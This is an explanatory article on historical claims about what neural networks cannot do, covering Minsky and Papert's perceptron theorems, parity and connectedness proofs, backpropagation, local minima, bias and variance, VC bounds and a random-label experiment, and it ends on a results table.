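# A priori limits on neural networks: what skeptics claimed and how the claims fared

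## What is an a priori limit on a neural network?

An a priori limit on a neural network is a claim that some kind of network cannot do a certain thing, based on the network's design or a general theory rather than on tests of a built network. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, which are set by training on examples. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have proposed limits on what networks could compute, on the training of large networks, and on the ability of networks to learn a grammar or follow a general rule.

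Doubts of this sort are older than computers. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recall that Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words into a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it. They also distinguish evidence available before training (the network's design, training objective and data) from evidence about the trained model's behavior and internal workings. A pure a priori argument uses only what someone could know before training.

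### Units, layers, weights and training

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is the strength of the connection that carries the number, and it can be positive or negative. In most networks the unit then applies a simple operation to the sum, such as replacing any negative value with zero, and passes the result on. Units that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. Each layer feeds the next, and the layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers. Without the operation that follows the sum, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

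A single unit is enough to show the arithmetic of training. One example is ADALINE, a device from the first period of neural network research (1950–1970). Liu (2024) records in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* that people adjusted the weights of its first version by turning knobs. Suppose a unit of this type receives inputs 1 and 2 and has weights 0.5 and 0.25. Its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. If the right answer is 2, the error is −1 and the squared error is 1.

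Gradient descent reduces the squared error in small steps. Each step uses the gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the squared error changes as that weight grows. Here the gradient is twice the error times the input, which gives −2 for the first weight and −4 for the second. Both are negative, so raising the weights will reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, the first weight rises by 0.1 to 0.6 and the second by 0.2 to 0.45. The output is now 1.5. Another step brings it to 1.75, and the error keeps halving with each step.

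Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the general rule as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)). Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the measure of error, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. In a network with hidden layers, backpropagation computes the gradient layer by layer, working backward from the output.

The transformer, the network design behind current language models, turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other positions in the text into each list. How much each position contributes depends on the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the list for "it" can take in information about "class".

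Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. Each new word is added to the text the network reads to produce the next one. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that transformers with chain of thought are strictly more powerful than transformers without it.

### Connectionism and symbolic AI

Connectionism is the view that intelligence can arise from networks of simple units that learn. Its rival, symbolic AI, builds programs from explicit symbols and hand-written rules for manipulating them. To form the English past tense, for example, a symbolic program might contain the rule "add -ed" and a list of exceptions. A network would instead be trained on many pairs such as "walk" and "walked" until its weights produced the endings, and no line of the program would state the rule.

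*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, traces both research programmes back to the 1950s. On the symbolic side, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a machine that manipulates symbols by formal rules has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. If symbol manipulation is necessary, any network that shows general intelligence must turn out on analysis to be a symbol system too. On the network side, Frank Rosenblatt, who developed an early network called the perceptron, thought that intelligent behaviour was hard to specify in advance, and that it was easier to build a physical system that learns and then investigate what it does.

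The two views can be compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* distinguishes radical connectionists, who want to remove symbolic processing from the science of the mind, from implementational connectionists, who hold that the brain is a network that runs a symbolic processor. On the implementational view, a network's success at language or logic is not evidence against symbolic processing.

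### Expressivity, learnability and generalisation

A claim that a network "cannot" do something may be about expressivity, learnability or generalisation. Expressivity is what a network could compute with the best possible weights. Learnability is whether training on realistic data finds weights that do the task. Generalisation is how well the network performs on cases that were not in the training data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls theories of approximation, optimisation and generalisation the field's classical triad, and they correspond roughly to these three concepts. According to Simon and colleagues' history, theorists began with expressivity and turned to generalisation once they came to see learning as a statistical problem.

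The unit with two inputs is small enough to show all three. No pair of weights can make it multiply its inputs, because doubling both inputs doubles any weighted sum but quadruples the product. We can know this without training the unit. This is a limit of expressivity with a complete proof, but the proof covers only this unit. A network with a large enough hidden layer, whose units also apply a further operation of the kind described above, can approximate multiplication to any desired accuracy over a limited range of inputs.

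A network can fail to learn a task even when it is expressive enough to do it. In the earlier example of turning 1 and 2 into 2, raising the step size from 0.05 to 0.25 makes the output jump from 1 to 3.5 and then drop to −0.25, with the error growing by half at every step. Weights that do the task exist, but this training procedure moves away from them.

The same unit also illustrates generalisation. With the smaller step size, training approaches the weights 0.7 and 0.65, which give the right answer on the training example, as do the weights 2 and 0 and the weights 0 and 1. But if the inputs are swapped, so that the unit receives 2 and then 1, the three settings give 2.05, 4 and 1. Since all three fit the one training example, which of them the unit learns depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to one generalisation rather than another that fits the same data.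 Here the bias comes from the starting weights and from the way gradient descent moves them.

The same gaps appear in transformers. Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s, and several theories predict that transformers will fail at it because no suitable weights exist. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on parity, and the models failed to fit even their training data. That points to an obstacle in training, so the theories probably gave the wrong reason for a failure they correctly predicted. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) offers a mathematical account of the obstacle. For long inputs, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely has many strings on which changing any single symbol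 doesn't change the output, whereas in parity every such change flips the answer.

Chain of thought widens the gap between what a transformer can compute and what it can learn. With chain of thought, a transformer whose weights are set by hand can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) compares this result with a recent theorem that, under certain assumptions, transformers with chain of thought can learn only a much narrower class of tasks well enough to handle longer inputs than those in training.

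A negative answer about expressivity is therefore more informative than a positive one, because training cannot find weights that do not exist, whereas a positive answer leaves the other two questions open. Altabaa and colleagues found this asymmetry when they compared seven theories with experiments. Predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. Many of the "easy" predictions came from weights that a theorist had constructed by hand, which training is not guaranteed to find.

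### Four kinds of argument

Some of the arguments are theorems about a class of networks. A correct theorem holds for every system that fits its definitions, so the dispute is over whether the systems engineers build fit them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 theorems concern perceptrons with one layer. Formal results on transformers, from Michael Hahn's in 2020 onwards, often concern simplified designs. In one of these designs, each position in the text attends to exactly one other position, so the transformer cannot tell whether 0s or 1s are in the majority. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers trained with ordinary attention, which blends many positions, learned the task. Other theorems, such as E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem on learning a language from example sentences, apply to learners of any design.

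Arguments from architecture use how a network works to infer what it will never do, without a formal proof. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks lack parts that combine as words do in a sentence. They concluded that networks cannot account for systematicity, the property that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", unless the networks merely implement a symbolic system. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that a model that writes one word after another will accumulate errors until a long answer goes wrong. A cruder argument is that a language model learns by predicting the next word, so predicting words is all it does and it cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it treats the objective used to train a system as a full description of what the system does.

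Critics have also argued that symbolic AI is limited by its design. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, held that analysing intelligent behaviour in the language of digital computers leaves out three human ways of handling information: a marginal awareness he called fringe consciousness, the ability to tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerance of ambiguity. He concluded that progress on activities that need these abilities would require a quite different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain.

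Arguments from scarce data start from how little evidence a learner receives. The best known is the linguist Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. He reasoned that the sentences children hear are compatible with many grammars, yet children reliably learn the right one without explicit correction, so innate knowledge must guide them. On this view, a general-purpose learner with the same evidence would have no reliable basis for choosing among those grammars. Statisticians had a related worry about networks with very many weights. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) summarises the classical expectation that a model with too much capacity for its data will overfit, matching the training examples closely but doing badly on new ones.

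Extrapolations from observed failures are only partly a priori. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network on the past tense of English verbs. It learned a set of 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training and did fairly well on verbs outside the set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected in 1988 that the network did poorly on some new regular verbs, which they took as a sign of a basic failing in connectionist models. The network's mistakes were observed, but the claim that all networks would keep making them was theoretical and needed other support. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued similarly from failures since 1998, and in 2022 he wrote that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, was hitting a wall.

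### Judging the arguments

We can test each of them by asking exactly what the author claimed, for which systems, on what premise, and what people later observed.

Whether evidence counts against a claimed limit depends on exactly what the claim says and which system it covers. Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is about children, and Millière and Buckner point out that language models do not directly challenge it, since the models train on orders of magnitude more words than any child encounters. Such models can challenge the stronger claim that nothing could learn syntax from data, even in principle. A theorem about transformers without chain of thought still holds when a transformer solves the problem using chain of thought.

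Some claims are hard to test by measuring performance. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Whether a high score on a language test is evidence against their claim depends on one's theory of meaning, which philosophers disagree about.

The main cases run from 1965 to the 2020s.

| Date | Who | Claim | Kind of argument |
|---|---|---|---|
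| 1965 | Chomsky | Children hear too little evidence to learn grammar without innate knowledge of it | Scarce data |
| 1965 | Dreyfus | Digital programs leave out ways of handling information that much human intelligence needs | Architecture (against symbolic AI) |
| 1967 | Gold | From example sentences alone, no learner can identify every language in certain broad classes | Theorem |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert | One-layer perceptrons cannot compute certain functions at any practical size | Theorem |
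| 1980s | Various researchers | Gradient descent will get stuck at poor weights that no small change improves | Architecture |
| 1988 | Fodor and Pylyshyn | Networks cannot explain systematicity unless they implement a symbolic system | Architecture |
| 1988 | Pinker and Prince | Networks match patterns but cannot master general rules | Observed failures |
| 1990s | Statistical learning theorists | Networks with too many weights for their data will do badly on new cases | Scarce data |
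| 1998–2001 | Marcus | Networks cannot extend an abstract rule to words outside their training | Observed failures |
| From 2020 | Hahn and others | Transformers of certain designs cannot solve certain problems at every input length | Theorem |
| 2022 | Marcus | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Observed failures |
| 2023 | LeCun | Errors accumulate in models that write word by word, so long answers go wrong | Architecture |

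## Did the 1969 book Perceptrons prove that neural networks could not work?

Perceptrons did not prove that neural networks could not work. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, proved theorems about machines with a single layer of adjustable weights, and those theorems still hold. They also gave an opinion, without proof, about networks with several adjustable layers, the kind in use today, and that opinion turned out to be wrong.

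### Rosenblatt's machine and the mathematical model of it

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built the Mark I Perceptron to sort images. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes a room-size machine with a grid of 400 light sensors. The *New York Times* introduced it in July 1958 under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". In Rosenblatt's basic design, fixed, largely random connections ran from the sensors to intermediate units. A final unit took a weighted vote of the intermediate units, and training changed only those weights.

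A theorem guaranteed that this training would eventually find correct weights if any existed, but left open which tasks had them. Minsky and Papert (1967) remarked in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing on this question. Their paper gave many of the book's main results two years before the book was published.

In Minsky and Papert's model, the input is a set of points, each active or inactive, and the active points make up a figure. The machine applies partial tests to the figure, each of which gives 1 or 0. It then multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. A partial test may be any function of the points it examines, so the model is far more powerful than a single unit. Without some restriction on the tests, there would be no limits to prove. *Perceptrons*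 (Minsky and Papert, 1969) points out that one test could then examine the whole figure and do the entire task.

The most important restriction in the book is on a perceptron's order, which is the largest number of points that any one of its partial tests examines. The order of a task is the lowest order of any perceptron that can do it. These definitions don't limit the number of tests or the size of the weights, so a proof that a task has high order rules out a great many machines.

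Some tasks that seem to require a view of the whole figure have a low order. A solid figure is convex if the line between any two of its points stays inside it. A perceptron can check this by testing whether the point midway between each pair of active points is missing, and accepting the figure only if none is. Each test examines three points, so the order is at most 3 however large the figure is. Recognising that exactly M points are active has order 2. If n points are active, the total 1 − (n − M)² is positive only when n equals M, and a perceptron can compute that total from tests on single points and pairs. Recognising a complete circle has order at most 4.

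### Parity, with two points and with three

Minsky and Papert proved that parity, the task of telling whether the number of active points is odd, has an order equal to the total number of points. With 400 sensors, at least one partial test would have to examine all 400.

The proof begins by rewriting each test as a formula. Let x₁ be 1 if the first point is active and 0 if it is not, and likewise for x₂ and the second point. The test "exactly one of these two points is active" then equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, where the product x₁x₂ is 1 only if both points are active. In the same way, any test on k points can be written as a weighted sum of products of at most k such variables.

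The next step is to average over symmetries. If some set of weights gives the right answer for every figure, the shuffled weights do too, because shuffling the points does not change how many are active. Including a constant in the total moves the threshold to zero. Adding up the totals for all possible shuffles then gives a new machine that still works, because a sum of positive totals is positive and a sum of totals at or below zero is at or below zero. In this machine every single point has the same weight, every pair has the same weight, and so on.

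The total now depends only on n, the number of active points. Among n active points there are n single points, n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so the total is a polynomial in n whose degree is at most the order of the perceptron. For parity, this polynomial must be positive at every odd n and zero or negative at every even n, so it must change sign at each step from 0 to the total number of points. A polynomial of degree k can change sign at most k times, so the order must be at least the total number of points.

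With two points, parity is the task called XOR, or "exclusive or". XOR requires a positive value at n = 1 and values of zero or less at n = 0 and n = 2. A perceptron of order 1 produces a polynomial of degree 1, which is a straight line, so its value at n = 1 is halfway between the other two and cannot be positive if they are both zero or less. A perceptron of order 2 succeeds with x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which gives 0, 1 and 0 as n goes from 0 to 2.

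With three points, order 2 is no longer enough. Every polynomial P of degree 2 or less satisfies P(3) − 3P(2) + 3P(1) − P(0) = 0. Parity requires P(3) and P(1) to be positive and P(2) and P(0) to be zero or negative, which would make the left side positive. Adding a test on all three points solves the problem. If each single point has weight 1, each pair −2 and the triple 4, the total is 1 for one active point, 2 − 2 = 0 for two, and 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 for three.

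The weights 1, −2 and 4 continue to double in size as points are added, and for 400 points the largest would be about 10¹²⁰. Minsky and Papert proved that tests built from products cannot avoid this growth if the machine must keep a fixed gap between its totals for "yes" and "no". Training that builds up the weights in small steps would need an impossible number of examples. They therefore thought little of the guarantee that training eventually succeeds, because trying every possible setting would eventually succeed too.

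Parity is much easier to compute with a different choice of tests. Suppose that one hidden unit switches on when at least one point is active, another when at least two are active, and so on. The output unit adds the first result, subtracts the second, adds the third, and keeps alternating. Two active points give 1 − 1 = 0, and three give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Four hundred hidden units are enough for 400 points, and every weight can be 1 or −1. The 1967 paper contains the general formula behind this construction. The construction is consistent with the parity theorem because each hidden unit depends on every point, and the theorem rules out machines whose tests each depend on only some of the points.

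### Connectedness

Telling whether a picture shows one object or several is a more natural task for a visual machine than counting points. A figure on a grid is connected if you can get from any of its active squares to any other by moving only between active squares that share an edge.

The introduction to *Perceptrons* gives a short proof that a machine cannot always tell whether a figure is connected if each of its tests covers only a small patch of the picture. The proof starts with a long figure in two separate pieces. Changing either end alone connects the pieces, but changing both leaves the figure disconnected, which is the same pattern as XOR. If the machine classifies the original figure and the two connected versions correctly, each change alone must raise its total above the threshold. No test covers both ends, so the two increases add together when both ends change, and the machine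 wrongly reports a connected figure.

A test with limited order may examine points that are far apart, so Minsky and Papert needed another argument for machines that use such tests. They started with a simpler problem, in which the points are divided into m boxes of 4m² points each and the machine must determine whether every box contains an active point. They proved that this task has order at least m.

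Two boxes of 16 points are enough to show how the proof works. Averaging over shuffles within each box turns the total into a polynomial in the two counts of active points. The right answers for the counts (1, 9), (0, 4), (1, 1), (4, 0) and (9, 1) are yes, no, yes, no and yes. These pairs equal ((t − 1)², (t − 3)²) for t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Substituting these squares for the counts gives a polynomial in t that changes sign four times, so its degree is at least 4. The substitution at most doubles the degree, so the original polynomial has degree at least 2.

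The box problem can be rewritten as a connectedness problem. Take a grid of 2m + 1 rows with 4m² squares in each, and make all the squares in the odd rows active. The figure is connected exactly when every even row has at least one active square joining the rows above and below it. A perceptron that recognised connectedness could therefore solve the box problem, so its order must be at least m. The grid has roughly 8m³ squares, so the required order grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of squares.

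On a grid with 21 rows of 400 squares, the theorem requires a test that examines at least 10 squares. In the book's introduction, Minsky and Papert stated a much stronger result, that a 100-by-100 grid with its opposite edges joined requires tests that examine many hundreds of squares. A modest collection of random tests, like Rosenblatt's, would be very unlikely to include the right ones because there are so many ways to choose several hundred squares.

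### The opinion about many layers

One of the theorems shows how much a further layer can help. Divide the points into three groups, A, B and C. A perceptron of order 1 can tell whether A has more active points than C, and another can tell whether B has more than C. Minsky and Papert proved that, whatever order is chosen, a perceptron of that order cannot tell whether both conditions hold once the groups are large enough. A network with only two hidden units can do so for groups of any size, because each hidden unit checks one condition and the output unit switches on when both are on.

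In the book's last chapter, Minsky and Papert offered a conjecture about networks with many layers. They saw no reason to suppose that the attractive features of the perceptron, such as its learning theorem, would carry over to these networks. They called it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject)" their intuitive judgement that the extension was "sterile", and they allowed that someone might find a powerful convergence theorem for such machines.

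The book's tone was less guarded elsewhere. Minsky and Papert dismissed most of the writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value". They described their motive as a "somewhat therapeutic compulsion" to dispel a "holistic" misconception about what such machines do. Readers who concluded that Minsky and Papert had condemned the whole approach had some grounds for it.

A single unit cannot compute XOR, but this was never an obstacle for networks. Yuxi Liu points out in *The Perceptron Controversy* that a single unit can compute NAND ("not both"), and that networks of NAND units can compute any logical function. A unit computes NAND if it outputs 1 when 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The popular version of the story still treats XOR as the book's main criticism. Lehigh University's online exhibit *Perceptrons; an Introduction to Computational Geometry*, for example, names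 XOR as a primary flaw the book identified and says that the critique made neural networks temporarily unpopular. The difficulty in the 1960s was training networks with several layers, because nobody had a good method for adjusting the weights of the hidden units.

### Did the book end research on neural networks?

Much of the decline in neural network research came before *Perceptrons*, the book usually blamed for killing the field. In *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy*, Olazaran (1993) describes separately how the controversy ended for Bernard Widrow's group, the group at the Stanford Research Institute, and Rosenblatt. He says the field was held back by the problem of training multilayer networks. Before 1969, Widrow's group had moved on to adaptive filters for signals, and the Stanford Research Institute group to symbolic AI and robotics. Rosenblatt kept working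 on perceptrons with less support and died in 1971.

Liu also places the death of connectionism in the 1960s and attributes it to technical limits to scaling. The book's introduction supports this account. Minsky and Papert reported that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with Rosenblatt's ideas, with generally disappointing results. The machines did well on very simple problems but quickly got worse as the problems became harder, and making them larger usually helped little.

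Despite the dates, Minsky and Papert may still bear some responsibility. Their main theorems were in print by 1967, so their arguments could have influenced people before the book came out, and the book may have discouraged newcomers afterwards. Olazaran argued in a 1996 article that the official reading, that neural networks had to be abandoned, came from symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy. He took the revival of networks in the late 1980s, when people rewrote this history, as further evidence that the debate could be interpreted in more than one way.

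Papert (1988) gave his own account in *One AI or Many?*, and said that he was not a neutral observer. He retold the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one inspired by the brain and the other, the artificial sister, made of computer programs. The artificial sister wants to keep the money of Lord DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, for herself. Minsky and Papert are sent to kill her rival with the book, like the huntsman in *Snow White*. In the tale, the book turns out to have shown much less than its readers believed. Outside the tale, Papert admitted that some hostility lay behind the research, but said that most of the motivation came from more fundamental questions.

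An expanded edition of *Perceptrons* appeared the same year. In its prologue, Minsky and Papert denied that they had interrupted a promising line of research. They thought progress had already stopped because the field lacked adequate theories. The epilogue discussed the new networks trained by backpropagation, which had learned XOR and other small problems. Minsky and Papert doubted that the networks would do as well on large problems, partly because they expected training to get stuck at poor weights. They thought that a mind needed many small, specialised networks rather than a single uniform one. Liu calls their view an "anti-scaling hypothesis". None of the 1969 theorems implied this prediction about larger networks, and networks with billions of weights later proved it wrong.

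### How many layers does connectedness need?

A later comment posted online under Minsky's name made the stronger claim that even a multilayer network needs roughly as many layers as the retina has points to tell whether an image shows more than one connected object. The writer admitted to having no decent proof, but argued that a network without loops cannot do the necessary recursion. The writer also said that adding layers increases complexity exponentially.

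This would be true of a network that started at one active square and spread to neighbouring squares, one step per layer. On a 32 by 32 grid, a figure that winds back and forth can contain a path of more than 500 squares, so the network would need hundreds of layers.

A much faster method uses a table, called an adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for every point. An entry is 1 if its row and column stand for neighbouring active points or for the same point, and 0 otherwise. A second table then has a 1 for two points if some point (possibly one of the two) has a 1 with both of them in the first table. This second table shows which points are at most two steps apart. Repeating the operation extends the range to four steps, then eight, then sixteen. Each round is equivalent to squaring the matrix and replacing every positive number with 1.

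On this grid, a path that never repeats a square has at most 1,023 steps. Ten rounds cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, so ten are enough. A network can carry out each round in two layers. The first checks every possible middle point for every pair of points, and the second records whether any check succeeded. One more layer sets up the table at the start, and two compare it with the figure at the end, for a total of 23 layers with no loops.

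The network must be very wide. A direct version of each round needs 1,024³ units, slightly more than a billion, to check the middle points, which is a lot of hardware for a small picture. But the number of units in each round grows as the cube of the number of points, whereas exponential growth would double it with every added point or so. The comment is therefore wrong about both the number of layers and the exponential growth.

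William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer can solve graph connectivity, the general problem of whether a path of links joins two points, if its number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If a standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the problem at every input length, even if its width grows as any fixed power of the length. In that case, the comment was correct that depth has to grow with the size of the problem, but it greatly overstated how fast.

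### What backpropagation changed

Rosenblatt's training procedure could not be extended directly to hidden layers, because it gave no way to work out how much each hidden unit had contributed to an error. Gradient descent could not help while the units used thresholds. Suppose a unit switches on when its total weighted input exceeds 1, and its only input is 1 with a weight of 0.5. Raising the weight to 0.6 leaves the output at 0, so the error does not change and the gradient is zero. If a smooth curve replaces the jump, a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output, and backpropagation can compute a usable gradient.

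Paul Werbos described backpropagation in the 1970s, and according to Liu he has the best claim to have invented it. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Liu attributes the delay to bad luck and to researchers who assumed that neurons send all-or-nothing spikes, wanted networks to build logical circuits, and feared that training would get stuck.

It is hard to say how much sooner networks could have succeeded. One commenter on Liu's post estimated that 1960s hardware, updating 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, could have trained a well-known 1990s backgammon network in about a day. A computer engineer objected that such hardware would have been unaffordable, because a network has to read all its weights to produce each output, while an ordinary program can reuse a small set of instructions. Both arguments are rough, and neither settles whether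 discovering backpropagation earlier would have changed much.

Backpropagation undermined the book's more general argument about learning. Minsky and Papert had written that little good would come of giving a high-order problem to a perceptron "whose partial functions have not been chosen with any particular task in mind". In a network trained by backpropagation, nobody has to choose the partial functions in advance, because training also adjusts the hidden units that compute them. Engineers found by experiment that the method worked, without the powerful convergence theorem that Minsky and Papert had imagined.

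The theorems about order still hold, as the comment posted under Minsky's name correctly said. They limit what a perceptron can represent, however it is trained. Modern networks avoid these limits because they have a different structure. In many image networks, for example, each unit in the first layer takes input from only a small patch of the picture. Later layers combine the results from neighbouring patches, so their units respond to larger and larger areas. If a single weighted vote replaced all those later layers, the network would be unable to tell whether a figure is connected, for the reason Minsky and Papert gave in 1969.

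## Did learning theory show that large networks could not be trained or would not generalise?

Learning theory did not show that large networks could not be trained or would fail on new cases. After backpropagation made networks with hidden layers trainable in the 1980s, critics expected gradient descent to stop at poor weights in large networks. They also expected a network with more weights than training examples to memorise the examples and learn nothing general. Theory did not guarantee that training would succeed, and the best-known guarantees about new cases did not cover large networks. But nobody had proved that a network without a guarantee would fail, and experiments later showed that many such networks succeed.

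### Would training get stuck?

A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves. It is a poor one if much better settings exist elsewhere. For example, a unit might multiply its one input by its one weight and output the result, or zero if the result is negative. With an input of 1 and a starting weight of −1, it outputs 0 when the right answer is 1. Small changes to the weight, such as raising it to −0.9, leave the output at 0, so the gradient is zero and training never moves the weight, although a weight of 1 would give the right answer.

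If the network gains a second unit with the same input and a starting weight of 0.1, and outputs the sum of the two units, the gradient for the new weight is 2 × (0.1 − 1) = −1.8. Gradient descent therefore raises the new weight until the error disappears, while the first unit's weight stays the same. Training now fails only if every unit starts with a negative weight. If positive and negative starting weights are equally likely, the chance of failure is one in four with two units and less than one in a million with twenty.

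Minsky and Papert still expected large networks to get stuck in 1988. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes the large number of separate minima as historically one of the most common objections to deep learning. But in 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman listed why backpropagation doesn't head for poor local minima as one of the field's open questions. He did so in *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS* (Breiman, 1995), a comment on papers submitted to a leading neural network conference.

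The number of weights may be part of the answer. Where the gradient is zero, the error can curve up or down in each direction, and the point is a local minimum only if the error curves up in all of them. *Connections between physics, mathematics and deep learning* (2018) treats each direction as a coin toss, so with D weights the chance of a local minimum is 2⁻ᴰ. When D is large, nearly all zero-gradient points would then be saddle points, which have at least one downhill direction.

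The coin-toss argument is crude because the curvatures are not independent. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) reviews a more careful result from statistical physics. In random error functions, local minima with high error become exponentially rare as the number of dimensions grows, and the remaining minima tend to have an error close to the lowest possible. Anna Choromanska and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for an idealised model of large networks in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014).

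These results were about random functions, so they needed testing on real networks. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* (2021) reports that experiments on a reduced set of handwritten digits agreed with the theory. Wilson describes a later discovery called mode connectivity. The weights that separate training runs arrive at had been thought to lie in separate valleys, but simple paths connect them, and the training error stays close to zero along these paths.

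A full proof is still missing. *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks* (2018) cautions that one prominent proof covers only networks without activation functions, plus some unrealistic special cases, and that even these networks have saddle points that could hold up training. Gradient descent does fail on some tasks, as it did on parity for the small transformers described earlier, but the claim that large networks in general would get stuck was folklore.

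### Bias and variance

The worry about memorising came from statistics. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) divided a network's expected error into squared bias and variance. When the same network is trained many times on different samples of data, bias is the gap between its average prediction and the right answer, and variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. If the right answer is 10 and two runs give 9 and 13, the average is 11 and the squared bias is 1. Each prediction is 2 away from the average, so the variance is 2² = 4. The mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, the sum of the two.

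This sum is a mathematical identity, so it holds for every learner. The dilemma was a further claim about what happens as networks grow. A small network has high bias because it can represent few functions. Geman and colleagues argued that a large one has high variance because it fits the chance details of its sample, so it needs a prohibitively large training set. They accepted that a network would eventually reach the best possible performance if it grew slowly enough as its data increased. But they considered the networks of the time, when trained on realistic amounts of data, "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning". In their view, learning complex tasks was essentially impossible unless designers built carefully chosen biases into the machine.

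Their own experiments gave this mixed support. They trained networks on samples of 200 handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, after flipping about a fifth of the pixels at random. As they added hidden units, bias fell and variance rose, but variance dipped again in the largest networks. They thought complications in training, including their decision to stop it early, probably caused the dip. The largest network had 24 hidden units and 6,418 weights, or 32 for every training digit. Three years later, Breiman's list of open questions included why networks with so many weights don't overfit.

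### The VC dimension and its bound

Learning theorists expressed the worry more exactly using the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which measures how flexible a class of machines is. It is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that the machines can label them "yes" or "no" in every possible way. A single threshold unit with two inputs has a VC dimension of 3. Three points that don't lie on a line have eight possible labellings, and a straight line can produce each of them. Any four points have at least one labelling that no straight line can produce. For the corners of a square, XOR is such a labelling.

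Suppose a class has VC dimension h, and n training examples come independently from the same source as the new cases. A standard bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / n]

The idea behind the bound is that a class with few possible labellings has few chances to match the training data by luck. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term for the single unit is 0.028, so we can be 95% confident that the unit's error on new cases is at most about 3 percentage points above its training error.

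The same formula is useless for a large network. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a certain two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so 103,072 weights are enough for 50,000 images. The VC dimension h of that network is therefore at least 50,000. When h equals n, the added term is about √(ln 2 + 1), or 1.30. The bound then guarantees only that the test error is at most 130%, which is true of any network because error cannot exceed 100%.

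*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on this period, observes that if such bounds had been tight, meaning close to the actual error, even a network with 100,000 weights should have been useless on new data. The theorem did not establish that the bounds were tight on ordinary data, so this was an assumption. Geman and colleagues had conceded in 1992 that the bounds were a kind of worst-case analysis and were not tight, though they thought networks would need large samples anyway.

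### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They trained each of four networks once with the true labels and once with random labels. Random labels contain no information about new pictures, so a network trained on them can do no better than guess on new pictures, with an accuracy of about 10%. The results below are for training without regularisation, which is any added measure to discourage complicated solutions. With the true labels, all four networks fitted the training pictures perfectly.

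| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

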